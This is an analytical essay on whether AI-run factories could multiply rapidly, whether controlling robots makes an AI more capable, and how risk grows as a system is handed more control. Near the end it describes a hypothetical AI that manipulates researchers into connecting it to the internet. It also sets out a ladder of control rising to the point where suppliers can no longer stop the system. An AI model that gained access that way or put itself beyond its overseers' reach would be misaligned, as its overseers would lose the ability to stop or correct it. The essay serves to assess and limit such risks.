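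The most useful single number would be the hours of human work behind each robot, from the mine to the finished machine, which would refine the headcount that Cotra proposed. If assembly plants no longer had workers but that total hardly changed, the work would have shifted to suppliers, and the machines would be no closer to building themselves. If the total fell towards zero, including the hours that go into the chips, the objection about missing parts would no longer hold.

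## How fast could automated factories multiply?

If machines could make all of each other's parts without human labour, the danger would depend partly on how quickly they could multiply. In the three years governments might need to agree on a rule, the number of machines would grow eightfold if it doubled every year, but by less than a quarter if it doubled every ten years. Published estimates of the doubling time range from weeks to several years, largely because they are estimates of different things.

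### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough calculations in their Forethought note. Both assume today's machinery and abundant AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

For the first, they divide the value of a factory's buildings and machines, $K$, by the value the factory adds in a year, $V$, which is roughly its sales minus the materials and services it buys:

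$$T \approx \frac{K}{V} = \frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

The figures are for all US manufacturing in 2022, in trillions of dollars. Davidson and Hadshar print them in billions, which must be a mistake, because hotels and other accommodation alone had \$579 billion in fixed assets that year, according to US Bureau of Economic Analysis data republished in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The mistake does not affect the ratio.

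This is how long the factories would take to produce new equipment equal to their own value if their output stayed constant. If each new machine went to work immediately, output would rise and the doubling time would be $\ln 2 \times K/V$, or 1.4 years. If a tenth of the equipment also wore out each year, doubling would take 1.8 years.

The ratio leaves out human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing equipment, but Davidson and Hadshar think automated plants would more than make up for this by running day and night. They also expect AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to a year or less. This adjustment is the weakest because it relies on the same guesses about better workers and better-run firms as their tenfold estimate. Without it, the doubling time stays at about two years.

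Their second calculation is for a humanoid robot that costs \$100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about \$40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much, and they double that again because AI would direct it as well as the most productive people work:

$$\frac{100{,}000}{40{,}000 \times 3 \times 2} \approx 0.42 \text{ years, or 5 months}$$

Davidson and Hadshar consider a five-month doubling time too fast. The robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the cost of the building over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in about a year, so the charge would be ten times as high. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks. Correcting for these problems gives a doubling time of one to two years. Removing the cost of human planning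 and design brings the estimate back to about a year, though Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method. They estimate on the order of a year in their main text, but "on the order of a few years" at the end of their appendix.

### A two-sector economy

Both calculations leave out most of the supply chain. They don't show whether mines, power stations and builders could keep up. Much of what US factories make, such as food and medicine, also can't become part of another factory. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, tries to include the whole chain in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

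He uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity and ore smelters buy. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

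A small example shows how such tables give a growth rate. Imagine an economy that makes only steel and machines, and in which machines do all the work:

- A machine in the steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in the machine shop builds one new machine a year, using 10 tonnes of steel.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If the economy has 150 machines, the best split is 50 in the steelworks and 100 in the machine shop. The steelworks makes 1,000 tonnes a year, exactly enough for 100 new machines. Fifteen old ones wear out, so the stock grows by 85, or 57 percent. If new machines start work throughout the year, the stock doubles every $\ln 2 / 0.57 \approx 1.2$ years.

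With 125 machines in the steelworks and only 25 in the shop, the economy would have more steel than it could use. It would build 25 machines and lose 15, so it would grow by less than 7 percent. An economy with plenty of machinery can therefore still grow slowly if it has the wrong kinds.

For any number of sectors, the same accounting is

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx + c$$

Here $x$ lists the yearly output of each sector, $A$ gives the materials each sector uses up per unit of output, and $D$ gives the replacements for its worn-out equipment. $B$ is the stock of equipment each sector needs per unit of yearly output, so $gBx$ is the new equipment required to grow at rate $g$. $c$ is what people consume. Von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, showed how to find the highest possible $g$ when $c$ is zero, and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

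### Binder's estimate of about a year

Binder applied this method to the US tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which cover 402 industries. He found that a fully automated economy using the production methods of that year could double its output roughly every year. Including construction time, doubling would still take well under two years. If people consumed half the output and reinvested the rest, doubling would take 20 months.

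His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives growth rates as he adds one cost after another. Converted to doubling times in years, they are:

| Costs included so far | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials, with free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
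| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output going to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Consumption affects the doubling time most, and it depends more on people's choices than on engineering. The cost of robots makes surprisingly little difference. Binder assumes that a \$30,000 robot working nearly all the time replaces about four workers. If replacing labour cost ten times as much, the doubling time with plants running as they do now would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Robots could be much more expensive or slower than he assumes and growth would still be rapid, as long as they could do every job.

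He gets similar results from less detailed tables for other rich countries, with an average of 1.3 years. He found no reliable data for China, which installs most of the world's new industrial robots.

Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker confirmation than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series. Both analyses also rely on the value of equipment in US statistics, so both would be affected if those statistics describe an automated economy poorly.

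### Starting from today's economy

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery now makes up 1.1 percent of US output, but would make up 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Today's economy is unbalanced, like the example with too many machines in the steelworks, but its surplus is in houses, shops and consumer services.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long the change would take if full automation arrived today and people kept their current consumption. He measures the economy's size by its energy output, because almost every industry needs energy and power stations require a lot of equipment. Energy output doubles in about four years, then again in about two. Machinery output doubles within months because it starts so low.

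Scrapping existing buildings and reusing their materials would save a few months at most. Investing a larger share of output helps only up to about 70 percent, because the industries that make equipment can't absorb more. Even if people consumed 80 percent of output, energy would double in under six years with plants running around the clock, not counting construction delays.

These results assume that a planner chooses perfectly, from the first day, which plants to expand. Real investors would make mistakes and wait to see whether the robots worked.

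### Production after a jump in demand

In their report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière look at how fast people have increased production. In 2025 the output of humanoids was doubling every 6 months, that of four-legged robots every 10 months, and that of robot arms about every 8 years. They trust the humanoid figure least, because very few humanoids are made and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

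Denain and Rivière also collected cases in which war suddenly raised demand. The table gives the factor by which production grew each year, with the doubling time that the later factor implies:

| Product | Before | After | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
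| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

In the cases considered most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. A similar increase would bring the doubling time for established kinds of robot down to 10 to 16 months. Governments achieved the wartime rates partly by ordering car makers to build weapons, and they might not give similar orders for robots. But robots that could replace most manual labour might attract more money than any of these products did.

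The time it takes to build a new factory sets a minimum delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is achievable in China regardless of cost, though 10 to 12 is usual. Elsewhere, a comparable new plant typically takes two years or more. In the West, converting an existing car plant is faster than building a new one. Ford re-equipped its Louisville factory for electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

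Their scenario begins with a huge jump in demand at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, especially with the supply of reducers. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, about 40,000 people to build them, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

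### Different questions behind the figures

In Denain and Rivière's scenario, production grows from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years, doubling every six to eight months. That is faster than Binder's yearly doubling, even though the scenario relies on human managers and workers rather than robots building robots.

Humanoid makers can expand quickly by drawing steel, electricity and workers from a much larger economy that barely grows. Binder's automated economy has no outside supply, so for it to double, its power stations, mines and steelworks have to double too. A boom in humanoids would therefore be poor evidence that an entire industrial system could copy itself.

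Denain and Rivière's figures are the better guide to the first few years after robots become useful, because they include people, factories and suppliers as they are now. Denain and Rivière expect robots that build robots to speed up production after the first few waves. Binder's figures are more relevant after that, if machines take over the rest of the production chain.

Binder compares his transition with their scenario. With plants running around the clock, his model reaches 20 million robots in about four years, which is broadly in line with theirs. This supports his starting phase but can't confirm the later doublings, which have no historical precedent.

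### If people still have to do some of the work

Binder's calculation depends on machines replacing all industrial labour. He says that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that this won't happen, and that they may be right. A forum user discussing Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder similarly writes that Binder's analyses show fast growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

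Binder doesn't think a few tasks that still needed people would matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

This works if most people can do the remaining tasks. It works less well for Lee's examples, the lone repairer at a remote mine and the engineer who knows how to keep a chip-making machine running. Training thousands of former office workers to do the engineer's job could take years. If the number of people with an essential skill doubled only every ten years, and each new plant needed the same number of them, the whole system would eventually double every ten years too.

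### Materials, energy and chips

Binder does not expect a shortage of minerals to prevent rapid growth. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large cost increases have little effect on the total. In his technical series, he estimates that after several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment, and mining iron about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Manufacturers could also switch from copper to aluminium in most electrical equipment.

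Energy is a tighter limit. Quadrupling the economy with today's methods would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the four hours of battery storage in its solar case was far too little, and Binder agreed.

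A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note argued that solar power also limits how fast a factory can copy itself. A solar panel needs time to generate as much energy as people or machines used to make it. If this energy payback time is $E$ years, a system that runs on such panels can't grow faster than

$$g \le \frac{1}{E}$$

Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, which means a doubling time of at least eight months even if energy were the only constraint.

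In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs solar panels to last one year instead of 25, using far less material. He calculates that a power grid built this way could double in weeks. The most extreme estimates come from this calculation, but it assumes solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and it covers only the power supply. He thinks vehicles, robots and chips might take longer because their supply chains are much more complicated.

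The method is particularly weak on chips. They are a small part of total spending, so they hardly slow growth in the tables, but more money may not speed up a supply chain with so few suppliers. When a commenter raised this, Binder replied that he was sceptical of a chip bottleneck but had not investigated it in detail. Another commenter suggested that makers could expand production of older chips much more easily than production of the most advanced ones.

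### Construction time and regulation

Slow construction delays growth because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simplified formula. If equipment would multiply at rate $a$ without any delay, and the average wait before it starts work is $L$ years, the actual growth rate satisfies

$$g = a\,e^{-gL}$$

Builders add materials gradually, so materials sit unused for about half the construction time on average. A system that would double every year without construction delays would instead double every 14 months if each factory took six months to build, and every 19 months if each took two years. The difference between Chinese and Western building times therefore changes the doubling time by only five months.

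Construction delays matter more when growth would otherwise be faster. A system that would otherwise double every three months takes a little under five months to double if construction takes six months, and over eight months if construction takes two years. Very short doubling times therefore require fast construction as well as efficient machines.

Rules that add a year to each project would slow growth without stopping it. A yearly limit on new plants or new electricity supply would end the doubling, as would a fixed supply of imported parts. Binder doubts that such limits would last, arguing that production would move to a neighbouring state or a rival country and that someone would eventually accept the profits.

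His argument is stronger for robot assembly than for the whole supply chain. A country that allowed unlimited robot factories would still need chips, machine tools and minerals from countries with stricter rules, or would have to build those industries itself. A few governments that controlled scarce supplies could slow that country down considerably if they agreed with each other.

### Learning curves and changes in method

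Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling assumes the production methods of 2017, which companies designed for human workers. In the third part of his series, he removes offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, and replaces durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. He also allows methods from as far back as 1947, which used more labour and less equipment and could make growth faster if robot labour is cheap. His central estimate of the doubling time then falls to between four and eight months, though he regards several of the changes as uncertain.

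Costs may also fall as production grows. Each doubling of the total quantity of a product made so far typically lowers its cost by a similar percentage, a pattern called a learning curve or experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before their cost halved. Robots that cost half as much could double in half the time.

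If cost halves after every $k$ doublings and the first doubling takes $T_1$ years, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_1\,\frac{1 - 2^{-n/k}}{1 - 2^{-1/k}} \text{ years}$$

If every doubling takes one year, ten doublings take ten years. If learning makes each doubling faster than the last, the ten take 5.8 years when $k$ is 5, 4.4 years when $k$ is 3, and 2 years when $k$ is 1. Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the economy as a whole is a $k$ of 3.

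The formula can't hold forever, since it would allow infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive extrapolation reaches a doubling time of less than a second. They use living things as a more sensible limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. On that basis, they suggest that the shortest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks.

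Learning curves for robots may also be a poor guide to everything else a factory needs. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum of energy, and this ratio has barely improved in decades.

His historical data are another reason for caution. When he applies his method to older US tables, assuming free labour, the maximum growth rate falls by more than half between 1947 and 2017. Companies spent those decades replacing workers with machines, which lowered costs but increased the equipment needed for each unit of output. Much of the learning reflected in past price data therefore came from using less labour. An economy without human workers would have no labour left to save, so further learning would have to reduce equipment and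 energy use instead.

### Telling one year from ten

The number of humanoids would not reveal which kind of growth was under way, since it could double every six months in either case. These measurements would be more useful:

| Measurement | If output doubles every year | If output doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment made each year per dollar of equipment in use, after replacing what wears out | about 69 cents | about 7 cents |
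| Yearly growth in energy output during the first doubling | about 19 percent, following Binder's four-year transition | about 7 percent |
| Machinery's share of total output | rises quickly from about 1 percent | can stay low |
| Equipment needed per unit of output | stays low or falls as production grows | may stay high or rise |

The first row is the most direct test, but only if it covers the whole supply chain. A robot assembly plant could easily produce far more than 69 cents of equipment per dollar of its own machinery, because its suppliers own most of the machinery used to make each robot. A fair test would include the steelworks, component makers and power stations that supply the assembly plants, and count everything the group bought from outside.

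Energy output is the easiest measure to follow, since most countries already publish it. Two years of growth near 19 percent would be strong evidence for the faster forecasts if most of the new power went to plants that make industrial equipment. Rapid growth in electricity for data centres alone would not be strong evidence, because a country can build data centres without automating its factories.

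Inspectors could also record how long new automated plants take to reach full output and how many hours people spend repairing them. A plant that opened after six months but then needed engineers to adjust it for another three years would be much closer to the ten-year case than its opening date suggested.

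## Does running machines make the AI itself more capable?

Automated factories could double in number every year without the AI that runs them getting any better at its work. More machines would let it do more, but the AI improves only if something the machines produce goes back into it. This could happen in three ways:

- Practice: robots record their own work, and training on the recordings improves the controller.
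- Experiments: machines build and test new designs or materials, and the results lead to better machines.
- Computing power: machines produce more chips and electricity, which allow larger training runs.

The answer also depends on which AI is meant. A plant might use one model to move its robot arms and a much larger one, of the kind behind chatbots, to plan production. Recordings of a gripper picking up bolts could improve the model that moves the arms without changing the planning model.

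### Learning from practice

A controller that learns from practice goes through a cycle. Robots attempt a task and record their camera images and joint movements. A person or a program judges whether each attempt succeeded. A data centre trains a new version of the controller on the recordings, and the robots use that version for their next attempts. Only the attempts have to take place in the factory.

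*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a test of this cycle with up to 96 two-armed robots. The researchers trained the robot foundation model π0 separately for each of five tasks. Training on human demonstrations produced controllers with an average success rate of 36.3 percent. Training on corrections, in which people took over when a robot went wrong, raised the rate to 81.0 percent. After that, the controllers learned only from the robots' own attempts.

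In this last stage, the model imitated only successful attempts, but failures determined which parts of those attempts it trained on most. When an attempt failed, software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searched all the robots' successful attempts for moments with similar camera images and joint positions. The model then trained on those moments more often. For example, if one robot kept jamming a plug against a power strip, the shared model would train more on recordings of robots that had pushed the plug in from the same position.

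| Task | Robots practising | Success before practice (%) | Success after practice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Plugging in a charger and moving a phone | 16 | 60.0 | 97.5 |
| Screwing a stool together | 32 | 81.7 | 93.3 |
| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2 | 98.3 |
| Average | | 81.0 | 97.3 |

Each success rate comes from 120 attempts by two robots that had collected no training data. The controllers also beat six people who operated the robots by remote control, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. This is easier than beating people who use their own hands.

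Whether human corrections or the robots' practice contributed more depends on the measure. Corrections raised the success rate by 44.7 percentage points, and practice raised it by 16.3. But practice cut the failure rate by a factor of 7, from 19.0 to 2.7 percent, while corrections cut it by a factor of 3.4. A factory has to deal with every failure, so the second comparison is probably more useful to it.

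While the robots practised, people still had to judge every attempt, put the objects back for the next one and repair the hardware. In the 96-robot run, a fault occurred about every 22 minutes, but faults took up only 1.3 percent of the robots' time.

Practising with more robots generally helped. In the phone-packing task, the controller succeeded 86.7 percent of the time after practice with 16 robots and 98.3 percent after practice with 96. With only eight robots, practice made the controller worse than before, perhaps because they collected too few kinds of success. These results are direct evidence that controlling more machines can make a controller more skilled, though the benefit may come simply from having more data, since each robot practised for the same length of time whatever the size of the fleet.

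The process tends to slow down as the robots improve. At first about one phone-packing attempt in five failed, so the robots needed roughly 480 attempts to collect 100 failures. By the end one in 60 failed, so collecting 100 would take 6,000 attempts. A large fleet can partly make up for this. If each attempt took two and a half minutes, 96 robots could make 6,000 in under three hours, not counting the time people need to reset the boxes. But the success rate can't rise above 100 percent, so the gains on any fixed task eventually run out.

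RECAP, the training method that more than doubled the rate of work on some tasks, follows a similar cycle. Physical Intelligence's paper on it, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives results for successive rounds. For folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds without human corrections, and successful folds per hour rose by half. For cardboard box assembly, each round added 600 attempts without human corrections and 360 with them. Output fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second.

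After each round, the developers retrained the original pre-trained model on all the recordings collected so far, rather than continuing to train the latest controller. They found this useful for avoiding drift. A better controller therefore helps mainly by producing better recordings. The method also explores very little. The robots mostly repeat what they already do, with small random variations, and depend on people's corrections to find different solutions.

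Kadam and Parsa report that a later model, π0.7, receives extra information about each recording, so that lower-quality data improves it instead of making it worse. A plant that could also train on its robots' clumsy attempts would get much more training data from the same amount of practice.

Practice can improve a single controller at several jobs, without a separate specialist for each. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 robots to improve one controller for eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The controller reached an average success rate of 95 percent, typically after only a few hours of real-world practice. That average covers tasks the robots had practised, so it is weak evidence of how well the controller would do on a new one.

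### The shortage of robot data

Epoch AI found that the largest robot models for handling objects typically use about 1 percent as much computation in training as the largest AI models in other fields. It fitted one trend to 14 leading robot models that developers had tested on real hardware and another to other AI models, then measured the gap between the two trends in August 2025.

This comparison favors robotics because it includes the computation used to train the language and vision models that many robot models build on. In a subset of ten models, the largest robot-specific training effort used about $10^{23}$ operations. Training Grok 4, xAI's July 2025 language model, used an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$, about 5,000 times as many.

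Many of the companies behind the strongest robot models also train much larger models, so they could use more computation if it helped. Epoch AI concludes that scarce data is a key constraint and that hardware may also play a part. This conclusion is informed opinion more than measurement, because it is based on correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary. Epoch AI also left important models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, out of its survey because it could not estimate their training computation.

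If data is the main limit, controlling many robots is valuable to an AI developer because the robots produce data as they work. Suppose a company had 10,000 robots, a year's planned output at UBTech's Liuzhou factory, and each recorded 20 hours of work a day. At 200,000 hours a day, they would take two and a half days to match the 500,000 suitable hours that City News Service reported worldwide. In 100 days they would record 20 million hours, which is on the scale typically needed to train a general-purpose model.

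Epoch AI points out that if the data and hardware limits ease, the computing power already available could lead to faster gains. People used to slow progress in robotics might then have little warning.

But hours are a poor measure of what a model can learn. Ten thousand robots loading the same bearing would mostly record the same movement, while a fleet spread across many workplaces would encounter more kinds of objects and problems. In a separate report on robot manipulation, Epoch AI says the main bottleneck is handling new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining, and that most demonstrations show robots trained for specific tasks in specific settings. A factory that makes one product would therefore help a model perfect one skill but teach it few others.

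### Building and testing better machines

Machines can also run experiments to improve the design of other machines. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) used an ordinary robot arm, which they called a "mother robot", to build small crawling robots by hot-gluing cubes together. Some cubes contained a motor, a battery and a radio, and the others were plain wood.

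Each design was a list of up to five instructions. Every instruction specified which cube to add, how to turn it, where to glue it and how its motor should swing. The arm put the finished robot in a test area, where a camera measured how far it crawled in four or eight seconds. Software kept the best designs for the next generation. It produced the others by changing instructions at random or by combining instructions from two earlier designs, and faster robots were more likely to be chosen as parents.

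The researchers ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. The average speed of the three fastest robots rose in all five, by between 44 and 139 percent. In the most successful case it rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres a second. Two of the experiments seem to have got stuck on very simple designs that crawled at 2.9 centimetres a second.

Iida later wrote in *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?* that the mother robot could make its "children" without human intervention. This is true of much of the assembly and testing, and about 96 percent of construction attempts succeeded. But people took the robots apart afterwards and removed the glue. In the final experiment, they also held unstable robots upright during assembly and started the search with good designs from the earlier experiments. That experiment produced the most varied shapes and the fastest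 robots, so people helped with the search for better designs as well as the cleanup.

The mother robot itself didn't improve. After 500 designs it had the same arm, gripper and selection software as before. It could not handle a robot heavier than 550 grams, which limited its children to three motorised cubes. Iida acknowledges that the children are too simple to become mothers. For the system to improve itself, the arm would have to build a better arm or design more effective search software.

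In another experiment, a robot improved its own body. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built rod-shaped modules that lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres and join at their magnetic ends. Six modules crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which merged and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh module and used it as a walking stick.

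The stick made the robot 66.5 percent faster on a 10-degree slope. Each step covered less ground, 0.20 body lengths instead of 0.27, but the robot took a step every 16 seconds instead of every 36. The robot's body became more capable, but no AI learned anything. People controlled the modules from a keyboard in all the physical experiments, sometimes by starting movements they had programmed in advance. They also built a course with a ledge and an obstacle that helped the robot fold itself up.

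A self-driving laboratory uses the same cycle for chemicals and materials. Software chooses a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next recipe. Measurement is a weak point. If the software misidentifies a compound, it will plan its next experiments around a material the robots didn't make. The speed of the experiments is another weak point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will accelerate research less in areas that depend on slow or expensive experiments than in areas where reasoning or simulation is enough.

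A better material would also improve the AI only indirectly, if at all. If a laboratory found a stronger magnet, a supplier would have to produce it in quantity, engineers would have to redesign the motor, and developers might have to retrain the controller for the new arm. The plant would then have better robots, but its AI might be no more capable. Better touch sensors would help the AI more directly, because they would record the information that Brooks thinks robot training lacks. Better chips would also help by making larger training runs cheaper.

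### More chips and electricity

Larger training runs have been a major source of progress in AI, so extra chips and power could make AI more capable. But many steps separate a robot factory from a training run. The factory's robots would have to build equipment for chip plants and power stations. The chip plants would have to make the chips, and builders would have to install them in a data centre. An AI company would then have to train a new model, test it and supply it to the factory. Nearly all of these steps happen outside the factory, and at present people decide whether each one goes ahead.

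Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three kinds of feedback loop in AI development. In a software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run AI on existing chips. A chip-technology loop adds better chip designs, so that a plant of the same size produces more computing power. A full-stack loop also includes making more chips, along with the factories and power they require. Only the full-stack loop depends on AI and robots running a large part of industry, and an AI could take part in the software loop without controlling any physical machinery.

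Software contributes a lot to progress. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation in notable training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of 3 each year. Improvements made after the main training run are worth another factor of 3, according to an informal estimate by Anthropic. Together these come to

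$$4.5 \times 3 \times 3 \approx 40$$

so more computing power contributes a factor of 4.5 a year, and better methods a factor of 9.

Better methods have also improved robot models. Kadam and Parsa describe changes to how the model OpenVLA is trained and how it generates movements. These changes raised its average success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 76.5 to 97.1 percent and let it generate actions 26 times as fast. People made these improvements, but an AI that could do the same research could improve factory controllers without first taking over any factories.

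The production of more chips may matter more later. In an analysis of who uses the world's AI chips, Epoch AI finds that a large share of AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to increase their own computing power faster than the world total by acquiring a larger share of it. If a company has a share $s$ of the world's computing power $W$, its own is

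$$C = sW$$

An AI company with a tenth of the world's computing power could in principle increase its own tenfold by acquiring the rest, without anyone making another chip. Once its share stops rising, its computing power can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI expects top laboratories to move towards this limit within a few years and says that faster chip production would then require dramatic economic changes. Robots that could build and run chip plants would be far more valuable to an AI company at that point than they are now.

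In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps bring about the next, is stronger for physical industry than for software. Their claim could be correct even if the AI in charge never changed, because robots can build more robots without learning anything new. In that case, the AI would gain only more machines to command.

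### Skill at a task and general self-improvement

Suppose a first round of improvement makes an AI better by $d$, and each gain leads to another $r$ times as large. As with the parts list of a self-copying factory, the gains add up to $d/(1-r)$ if $r$ is below 1. At $r = 0.5$, the total levels off at twice the first gain. Improvement continues without limit only if $r$ is 1 or above. Practice at a fixed task can't keep $r$ that high because there is less and less left to gain. In Physical Intelligence's clothes-folding test, success passed 90 percent after the first round, and the second round mainly increased the speed.

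For improvement to keep going, the AI would have to get better at improving, for instance by learning unfamiliar jobs from fewer examples or inventing better training methods. The practice experiments measured success and speed at particular tasks, not the ability to improve. Similarly, a person who packs phones all year gets very good at it without becoming much better at learning chemistry or designing a gearbox.

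For now, AI is less likely to improve its general abilities through factory work because robot controllers are separate from other AI systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes the two fields as only weakly connected. Robotics laboratories mostly train their own models on their own data, so new releases of the most advanced general models don't usually lead to better robot models. Factory recordings are also unlikely to improve a general model much if it never trains on them. This could change if one large model controlled both planning and movement, because what it learned on the factory floor might then affect its other work.

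Robots have improved their own controllers through practice, with people judging the attempts and resetting the objects. A machine has improved the designs of much simpler machines. Larger training runs produce better AI, but the claim that AI-run factories will supply the chips for them is still untested. None of these experiments shows an AI using a factory to improve its general ability to learn or to design AI.

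To test whether practice gives a controller more than the skills it has practised, researchers could let a fleet practise ten jobs, then count how many human demonstrations the controller needs to learn an eleventh. If it needed 100 demonstrations before the practice and 95 after, it would have gained little beyond the ten jobs. If the number halved each time the fleet's experience doubled, the controller would be getting better at learning, and every new robot would add to that ability.

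## Does risk rise evenly as sensors and actuators are added?

A controller can do more harm when its owner connects it to more equipment, even if it never learns anything new. People who want to extend control step by step rely on each step being small enough that a failure does little damage. The number of devices added is a poor measure of how much damage a failure could do. A tenth camera may make no difference, while a purchasing account, which isn't a physical device, can give a system access to almost any machine on sale.

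### Abilities and affordances

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, separate what an AI system is able to do from its affordances, the resources and channels through which it can affect the world in a given deployment. The team, from the London organisation Apollo Research, counts robotic actuators among these channels, along with internet access and even a monitor with a person looking at it. The team distinguishes three sets of capabilities:

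- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do if someone gave it the right affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

For example, a language model that can't add two six-digit numbers may still get the answer if it can browse the web and find a calculator. Similarly, a factory arm with a small two-fingered gripper can't lift a sheet of glass. But if its controller can also order and fit new parts, the arm could lift glass, even though the engineers who tested it never saw it do so.

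The same model can therefore carry very different risks in different plants. Suppose a controller handles 1,000 objects a day and drops one of them. If the objects are foam blocks, someone just has to pick one up each day, but if they are 20-kilogram castings that pass over a walkway, the same error rate could kill someone within a week.

Sharkey and colleagues note that behavioural tests can show that a system has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. A controller's clean record in a fenced cell is therefore limited evidence of what it would do with a machine tool and a budget. They recommend an audit before any change in affordances, with an enforceable plan for what happens if the results are bad. Their concern was catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, and a full audit for every new proximity sensor would waste time. A plant could reserve full audits for changes that give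 a system a way to obtain more equipment or make it harder to stop.

A very capable system might also gain affordances that nobody planned to give it. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a system that can reach the world only through a terminal used by researchers, and that manipulates them into connecting it to the internet. A language model that advises the plant's operators has an obvious way to do this because it talks to the people who grant access, while a controller that outputs only arm movements does not.

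### A ladder of added control

The table shows a simplified order in which an owner might hand over control. Real plants could skip rungs or start in the middle.

| Added control | New harm | Who can stop it | Human work it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sensors | Leaks about people, processes and weak points | Plant staff, by cutting the data feed | All physical work and all decisions |
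| Advising operators | Bad advice, false alarms, loss of skills | Any operator who ignores the advice | All physical work, and checking the advice |
| One fenced arm | Damaged goods, and injury to anyone inside the fence | The operator, with the emergency stop | Loading, clearing jams, repairs, inspection |
| Several linked cells | One error spreads along the line | The line supervisor | Changeovers, repairs, choosing what to make |
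| Machine tools and purchasing | Tools, products and spending that nobody approved | Managers, banks and suppliers | Deliveries, installation, skilled maintenance |
| Repairing and building its own robots | A fleet that can grow without human labour in the plant | The owner, parts suppliers and the power company | Work at outside suppliers, including power and chip plants |
| Energy and chip supply | Suppliers can no longer stop it by refusing to deliver | The owner or a government, perhaps only by force | Possibly none, if machines also run the mines and transport |

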